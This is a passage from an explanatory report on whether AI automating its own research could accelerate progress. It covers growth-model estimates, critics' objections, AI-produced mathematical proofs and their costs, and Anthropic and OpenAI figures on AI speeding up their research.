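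An author count based on a narrow definition of a subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the subfield uses, and one based on a broad definition includes people who contributed nothing. Chan and colleagues point out that these errors distort r only if the number of wrongly classified researchers grew at a different rate from the rest.

A more serious problem is that AI companies bought far more compute during the same years. Some improvements, including the transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), save much more compute on large models than on small ones. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers would therefore overstate r for a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing.

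The number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but existing estimates of r for AI use the compute needed to train one. Better training may produce a more capable researcher, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that is worth. The estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which makes r too low.

Forethought estimated a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration, provided that regulation and other human obstacles did not prevent it. The published estimates give little reason to think the chance is much higher or lower.

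### A tenfold faster pace within about 1.5 years

Chan and colleagues turn Ho and Whitfill's results into a projection. Averaged over the three subfields, the central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Their difference, 0.39, is the exponent on A in the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The projection starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software alone raises training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at the present rate takes about five weeks.

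This projection is conditional on several things:

- AI already does all of the research when the 17 months begin.
- The effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A.
- r stays at the estimated level while A rises 512-fold.
- Neither data nor compute for experiments holds the work back.

The projection also depends on an unusually high value of λ. Jones's model does not allow λ to exceed 1, because researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so teams would have to become more productive per person as they grow. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear.

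That change may be too harsh, because steady growth in the past determines only the ratio of λ to β. With r kept at about 1.39 and λ lowered to 1, the pace takes about 23 months to increase tenfold. With the same r and λ at 0.6, it takes about three years. Two researchers could therefore agree on r and still disagree by a factor of two about how long society would have to prepare.

The projection is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. The millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues expect from full automation might well shorten the first doubling too.

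### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Jones's equation counts researchers without regard to ability, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to running more copies of a mediocre AI system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the growth that results from L = C × A a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

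Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. These terms differ slightly from everyday use, because doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency, not capability.

Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. If AI can write code but cannot choose which experiments to run, greater efficiency produces more code, but people still choose the experiments, and their speed eventually limits the project. If AI learns to choose experiments without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to divide the same compute among more tasks, so the supply of AI labour does not grow. In the long run the slower kind of improvement determines whether research accelerates, so Tadepalli calculates a separate r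 for each and requires both to exceed 1.

He combines four estimates of efficiency growth and finds that efficiency doubles about every nine months. The staff of leading AI laboratories doubled about every 9.7 months. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

No complete list of AI research tasks is available, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly, using METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more compute. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how human work is divided between short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting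 r for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the draws.

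Estimates of efficiency progress disagree too much to settle whether research done by AI would accelerate or fade. One measures how fast the price of running openly available models fell for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It finds a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Another comes from retraining older kinds of model with and without individual innovations. It finds only about 9% a year if the gains that depend on the scale of computing are excluded. Dividing each by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 1.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

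The model also omits compute for experiments. Some research tasks always remain for people, so it describes the approach to full automation rather than what happens afterwards. In the model, an AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some forecasters consider especially important.

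### Would AI researchers run out of ideas too?

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses drug development as one example. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but in the 2000s the same amount yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape this pattern, because the problem itself makes good ideas scarce, whoever works on it.

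Even if Thorstad is right about depletion, acceleration is still possible. Jones's equation already includes this depletion as β, which applies to people and AI alike, but AI changes the supply of researchers. Thorstad notes that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, and that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The disagreement is therefore about whether λ or β is larger, and showing that β exceeds zero does not settle that.

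Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. In the worked example, the gains from a growing AI workforce also compound, so progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. With β at 0.4, ten doublings cut the growth that a fixed workforce achieves to a sixteenth. Over the same ten doublings, the AI workforce grows 1,024-fold, which multiplies the pace by 64 when λ is 0.6, so progress ends up four times as fast as at the start. With β at 0.8, the growth that a fixed workforce achieves falls to 1/256, and progress ends up at a quarter of its original speed.

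His doubts about how long an acceleration could last are harder to answer. World population growth is a precedent for an acceleration that faded. According to Forethought, the five doublings that took population from 200 million to 6.4 billion in 2000 lasted about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Each increase in population helped produce the food and ideas that supported still more people, so r was above 1. A well-known model published in 1960 extended the acceleration and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

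Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 for AI, because computation has physical limits, but they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Researchers cannot determine this from past data on r, which cover only the progress made so far. Thorstad makes the same criticism of David Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could design. One early success does not show that returns will stay high through many later rounds.

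Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this contrast depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. L = C × A also does not require greater intelligence, because twice as many AI researchers of the same ability satisfy it. But if more researchers cannot make up for a lack of ability, as Tadepalli argues, slow gains in intelligence could still hold research back.

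### Is linear progress the rule?

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued more broadly in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, and a larger empire can conquer more land, but bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposing reactions keep their progress linear or S-shaped. Science was his closest comparison with self-improving AI. He thought that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, even though scientists had better tools and more knowledge to build on.

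Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His most direct counterexample to the claim that no complex system can compound its gains is the world economy, which has grown exponentially. Some inputs failed to keep up, but people found ways around the shortages. Otherwise, growth would have stopped when the world ran short of wheat in the Middle Ages. The example refutes the claim, but it is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth is only growth at a steady percentage rate, and the number of workers and inventors was rising too.

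Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent science had progressed linearly, and blamed human bureaucracies. Jones's equation offers another explanation, because A rises in a straight line when the workforce is fixed and β equals 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of β for AI software average 1.01, which implies almost exactly this. Linear progress by a fixed group of people would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not rule out acceleration once each improvement also enlarged the group. But with β at 1, acceleration would require λ to exceed 1, which Jones's model does not allow. If Chollet's pattern holds for AI research and additional researchers duplicate some of one another's work, progress fades.

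Yudkowsky's reply also addressed Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers' brains running 1,000 times faster while they still used ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. If a researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster counts as 1,000 ordinary researchers, this implies a λ of about 0.57. AI research would then accelerate only if β were below 0.57, but Yudkowsky did not estimate how quickly ideas in AI become harder to find.

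## Whether AI inventors would be good enough and cheap enough

The equation L = C × A counts AI systems as researchers, which makes sense only if they can do a researcher's work. A laboratory will also want many of them only if they cost less than a researcher's pay. The best public evidence on both points comes from mathematics, where AI systems began in 2026 to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A computer can check some proofs within hours, whereas a new drug or aircraft needs years of trials.

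### Set tasks, new results and the choice of problems

Set tasks have answers that somebody already knows. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal standard on such tasks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Producing a new result is harder because nobody knows the answer or whether existing methods can reach it, but a person can still supply the question.

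Choosing a question worth the effort is a separate skill from answering it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a larger one) he needs than to prove them.

An AI system that could solve any problem would greatly speed up research, even if it could not identify which problems mattered. But people would then have to choose the problems, and they would eventually limit the pace, as in Tadepalli's model.

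Success at set tasks is weak evidence of the ability to invent. First Proof gave AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that when the organisers ran four systems in the second round, answers to 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. In Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, which used important unsolved problems, the best system had a success rate of 3% and the other four solved none.

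### Sixty-eight open problems

Most news of AI solving open problems comes from the companies that built the AI. As the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture, companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They also tend to leave out what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, to supply this information.

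Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems that were still open. Anyone who settled one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human guidance. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

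No person had settled any of the 68 conjectures. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released settled two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it settled three more problems. One was a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. How small can the largest number be in a set of *n* whole numbers with this property? If each number is double the last, starting from 1, the largest is half of 2^n, and Erdős conjectured that no set could do better than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is big enough.

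Astra's successes were concentrated on a few problems. It settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. Because most of the problems were beyond Astra's reach, a user could not treat the 3% success rate as the chance of solving any given problem and expect to succeed by trying repeatedly.

Requiring Lean probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite.

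By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 previously unsolved problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow whose solution carries a $1 million prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results.

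International Business Times reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each group of published results answers one problem, about 9% of the attempts led to something worth publishing. Nobody outside the company can say how hard the other 91% of the problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

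Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and accepts that some of the results without one could be wrong. It withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two others, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate may be higher, because experts need far longer than a few days to read 722 papers. Sutherland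 expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, and some to contain serious errors.

A proof in Lean does not settle every question either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code published alongside it and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The article also says that outsiders cannot check a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, which OpenAI claimed on 26 October. OpenAI has left the decision to release it to a committee of five physicists, who first want to be convinced that it is correct.

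Even when an AI produces a correct proof, the main idea may have come from people. Researchers were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its result, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, the result shows that AI can finish a difficult proof, but not that it can come up with the main idea.

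An earlier OpenAI result is better evidence of invention. In May 2026 a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the proof as the first historically significant one from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, other important problems were solved with related techniques, and within weeks human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result.

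There is much less evidence that AI can choose its own problems. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions in the October release itself, because these were so specialised or so contrary to expert belief that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, it is hard to judge from the published papers how well the model chooses problems, because OpenAI selected which results to release.

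The record in mathematics therefore supports part of premise 1. AI systems can now produce new results that experts consider important, at least on some problems, but it is still unknown whether they can choose what to work on as well as a leading researcher can.

### What one result costs

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results from an internal version of Astra. The company gave a cost of roughly $2,000 for the results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi called this a fantastic price but pointed out that it excluded failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra.

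A fairer figure for the cost of using an existing model spreads the failures over the successes and adds the time that people spend on each result:

*cost per result = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed + cost of human checking*

If some claimed results are wrong, checking costs more for each result kept. When only half hold up, people have to check two, on average, for every one they keep.

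The Erdős test gives real numbers for the first part. For the second, suppose for illustration that a mathematician costs an employer $200,000 a year, or $4,000 for each of 50 working weeks, and takes two weeks to understand a solution and write it up.

| Basis | Compute | Solutions | Compute per solution | With human checking | In weeks of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 limit, as scored | about $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $18,000 | 4.5 |
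| Actual spending in the same run | about $37,000 | 3 | $12,000 | $20,000 | 5 |
| All attempts by Epoch AI | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 | over $52,000 | over 13 |

The first two rows differ because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices. At Astra's own prices, each failed attempt cost between $545 and $572. The extra spending allowed Astra to find a third solution, at $405, which the official score excludes.

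Based on the first row, Astra is cheaper if a mathematician would need more than four and a half weeks to solve one of these problems, which seems a safe assumption for conjectures that had been open for decades. A fair comparison also has to include failed human attempts. A mathematician who worked on such problems for ten years and solved one would have cost $2 million.

Hourly rates are a poor guide here because they exclude the hours of unsuccessful work, which account for most of the cost. Astra's two scored solutions cost about $15 per hour of working time, while the mathematician costs $100 per hour of a 40-hour week.

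The comparison holds only for problems that AI can solve. Nobody had solved 51 of the 68 conjectures by the end of October, so the cost of solving them is unknown. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted by thezvi, also points out that nobody knows what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs. Most mathematicians have to teach, and AI companies may now account for a large share of all the money spent on proving theorems.

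As compute becomes cheaper, human checking accounts for a larger share of the total cost. OpenAI's average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Studying all 372 groups of results, at two weeks per group, would take one mathematician about 15 years and cost $3 million. First Proof needed thirty referees to judge 39 submissions. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting before it can teach mathematicians much.

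Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but people still have to work out what the proof means and whether it is useful. In AI research, a laboratory can often test an idea by running an experiment, so checking would depend more on compute than on people's time.

### Cheaper tokens and the price of a finished task

Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. Cottier and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of the drop came from cheaper hardware. The study of openly available models that Tadepalli cites excluded the effect of cheaper hardware and found a 3.2-fold improvement a year.

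The price of a finished task can rise even as the price per token falls, because a harder task needs more tokens and often a more expensive model. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next problem takes thirty times as many tokens, solving it costs three times as much as the last one. According to Mint, OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours and then spent another 17 formalising and verifying the proof.

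The price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of solving a problem. In the Erdős test, Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra solved two problems and Sol solved none. Even for the same model and problem, the cost varied widely, with Astra's six solutions to one conjecture ranging from $47 to $271.

Premise 2 concerns the price of work at the level of a top inventor. The falling price of last year's abilities does not establish that price, but it does suggest that a high one would not last. Bowden objected to Good that a machine as intelligent as a person would be uneconomical. If the first AI system to match a top engineer cost 100 times the engineer's salary, and its price then fell 9-fold a year, it would cost the same as the engineer after about two years. At 3.2-fold a year this would take four years, and at 900-fold, eight months. These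 rates come mostly from benchmarks with known answers, so they may not hold for invention.

### How many AI researchers today's computers could run

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on a method that Denain, Ho and Sevilla published in October 2025. It divides the number of tokens that a company's computers can produce in a day by the number that an AI system needs for one day of a researcher's work:

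1. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.

Chan and colleagues then allow for the possibility that their estimate of the tokens needed for a day's work is about ten times too high or too low. This gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to the lower end.

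The calculation uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, which the company now needs for its customers. It also treats the tokens that a current model produces in eight hours as a full day's work by a top researcher. Future systems might need many more tokens to reach that standard. If they needed 100 times as many, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, and the lower one from 2 million to 20,000. Both would still exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ, so the conclusion that AI researchers would greatly outnumber human ones would still hold. The calculation does not cover whether the company would have enough chips left for all their experiments.

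The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues use the same price data to argue that the number of AI researchers could grow that much in months or years. A 100-fold fall in the compute needed to run each one would be enough. As with the expensive engineer, this would take eight months at the fastest of the rates above and about four years at 3.2-fold a year. The slower rate is the better guide to what software alone could do because it excludes the effect of cheaper chips.

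### Why a million copies are not a million times as productive

Doubling a factory's workers, machines and floor space can double its output, but doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, because some may make the same discoveries, and a repeated discovery adds almost nothing. The growth model accounts for this duplication through λ. At the illustrative value of 0.6, a laboratory that grew from 1,000 researchers to a million would work about 63 times as fast, rather than 1,000 times.

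The economist Phil Trammell thinks even this is too generous for very large workforces, because the standard model still assumes that a big enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat this several times.

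AI research has two limits of this kind. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them. The researchers also have to coordinate, because a million of them are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

A new copy of an AI system starts with everything its predecessors knew, and it can read their code and records without the years of training a person would need. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when AI takes over research from people. But copies tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI teams to be more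 diverse in their thinking than human teams, but at present AI teams are much less diverse.

The tools for dividing and combining research can improve too. Trammell calls them "parallelization technology" and cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the standard result that progress accelerates when r is above 1 still holds. If they improve more slowly than the supply grows but faster than AI itself improves, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If the tools can sustain only exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

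An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but it is no longer enough. The historical estimates of r cannot show whether the limit would prevent an explosion, because they come from years when there were too few researchers for the limit to matter much. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, and his doubts are mainly about its timing. He also points out that AI researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous, and that better judgement about which ideas to try would speed up research even if extra copies added nothing.

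Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far each group gets in the same time. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

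## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies publish several kinds of figures on how much their models help build the next ones: the share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks it carries out, its scores on research benchmarks, the time it saves researchers, and the pace at which the models themselves improve. These are listed from the weakest evidence of a feedback loop to the strongest. A company could do very well on the first four without its models improving any faster than before, if AI sped up work that wasn't limiting progress.

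Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which collected them from its own staff and sometimes used its own models as graders. The company was also preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026. The figures may still be right, but outsiders have had little chance to check them.

### Code written by AI

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts only lines of production code that the company could trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the company can't trace all of Claude's work and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

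Neither number shows how much faster the engineers work. Typing code is only part of their job, so automating it can save only the time it used to take, as with Engelbart's document tools, and checking the AI's code may use up that saving. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects to the measure because nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up. The share also depends on whether a company counts single-use scripts. Redwood, which studies the risks of advanced AI, still thinks the share of merged code may be worth tracking because it has some predictive value.

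Output per engineer is slightly better evidence. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years with no increase. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for quality.

Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would not otherwise have made them.

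### Tasks that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most at present:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It does large parts of a task under close human direction.
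- At AL4, AI "leads". It does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution without anyone's help.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the scale measures how independently AI works, so a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without finishing any sooner. If the supervisor has to read everything Claude produced before trusting it, a task that Claude leads may take longer than one it shares with the supervisor.

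Anthropic derived the index from internal documents and messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two weaknesses that the company acknowledges. There is no standard method for such measurements, so another company's 26% might mean something else, and using AI to evaluate work that AI produced carries risk. If the grader is consistently too generous, the index will be too high. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided that the grading did not change.

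Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people already limit how much its agents get done. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in August agents directed by individual employees worked six times as many hours as those employees did. Yet agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the agents' hours include this waiting, they were active for only about 1.2 hours per hour an employee worked. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

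In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

### Scores on set research tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and every version must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

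The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, as Anthropic warns, so it does not mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. If Claude cut the code's running time from 52 minutes to one, it would score 52, but if an expert had already cut it to two minutes before the test, the same final program would score only 2. Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more reliable because everyone starts from the same code.

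AI performs best where a program can score each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues describe the companies' own test results as mixed, with models generally beating people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solving few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues say that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

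The gap between tests and real research was already a concern in 2025. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, models beat people for the first two hours and then fell behind, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. METR's Charles Foster considered the test only an early warning sign because its problems were self-contained and easy to check. Newer models have overcome much of this limitation on longer tasks, but their best results still come from problems that are easy to check.

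### Open-ended research

Anthropic has also tested Claude on research without a fixed method. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model ends up no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute.

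The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation for a feedback loop, because a method that works only on small models does not improve the next large one.

A second test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better step. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

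The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the models only had to beat a weak choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview won about 42% of the time across both sets, but nobody knows how often each kind of moment occurs in ordinary work. The test therefore shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it matches a researcher's.

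Results from outside the large companies are similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than 100 language researchers rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. They also cite a 2026 account of four attempts at autonomous research that showed weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it. Chan and colleagues report that an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

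### Time saved by researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Excluding work that nobody would otherwise have done makes this a better measure than counting lines of code. But the answers are guesses, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

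There is good reason to distrust such guesses. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed that it had made them 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date, because the trial tested the tools of early 2025 and coding agents have improved enormously since then. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

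In May 2026, METR followed up with a survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such numbers hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Unlike METR's earlier study, the survey did not use random assignment, so it cannot show how much the respondents overestimated their gains.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not measure the effect on AI progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and working faster does not supply it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which would be about 40 given the reported uplift of four. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that progress would double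 if every researcher worked about five times as fast. It estimates that the corresponding figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is about eight.

These estimates lead to very different conclusions from the same survey. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, as in Jones's equation.

| Estimate | Uplift that would double progress | Pace of progress if uplift were really fourfold |
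|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | about 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold | 1.8 times |

### Faster progress of the models

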